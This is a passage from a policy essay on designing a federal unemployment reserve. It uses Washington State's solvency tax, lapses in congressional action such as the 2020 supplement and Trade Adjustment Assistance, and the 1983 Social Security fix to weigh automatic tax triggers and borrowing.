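Washington State already measures its unemployment account in months of benefits. The Washington Employment Security Department's *Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Forecast* (2026) projects that the account will cover 6.7 months of benefits at the end of September, low enough to require an extra "solvency tax" on employers in 2027. The account held about $3.5 billion in March. If the balance stays near that level, each of those months represents about $520 million in benefits. That is about 15 percent of what all the states together pay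 in an ordinary month, far more than Washington's share, so the state must be basing its monthly figure on a severe recession.

One objection is that legislatures miss deadlines. The $600 weekly supplement that Congress added to unemployment benefits in the pandemic ended on July 31, 2020, when more than 10 percent of the labor force was out of work. Congress did not pass a replacement until late December. In between, the president used disaster money to pay a smaller supplement for about six weeks. Congress had still not renewed Trade Adjustment Assistance four years after it lapsed.

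A reserve might make Congress more likely to delay, because members can put off a hard vote while the payments continue. A reserve that lasted longer would not necessarily help. Its main advantage is that any period of more than two years includes a congressional election, so voters would have a say before the money ran out.

Congress does sometimes act in time. In 1983, it raised payroll taxes and scheduled a higher retirement age when Social Security was a few months from being unable to pay full benefits. The date was known, and tens of millions of voters would have noticed a smaller check. Trade Adjustment Assistance had few recipients, and most voters never knew that it had lapsed. A fund paying 17 million people would be more like Social Security, while one paying a few hundred thousand bookkeepers would be easier to forget, although it would also cost little to continue.

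It is safer to decide in advance what happens if Congress does nothing. Shrinking payments in steps would stretch the money only a little. In the 10-point shock, halving payments after six months would make a reserve of 1 percent of GDP last until month 13 instead of month 10. Or the original law could schedule a tax to start when the reserve is nearly empty unless Congress votes to stop it. Washington State's solvency tax works like this, and so does the increase in federal unemployment tax that California employers pay each year the state stays in debt.

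It would be hard to let a tax large enough to continue the payments start automatically, though. Covering the $213 billion annual cost of the 5-point shock would take a consumption tax of about 2 percent on half of all consumer spending, and the tax would begin while 9 percent of the labor force was out of work. Letting the fund borrow for the first year or two would delay the tax until a better time. The law would then also need a date for the borrowing to end, and Congress could miss that date too.
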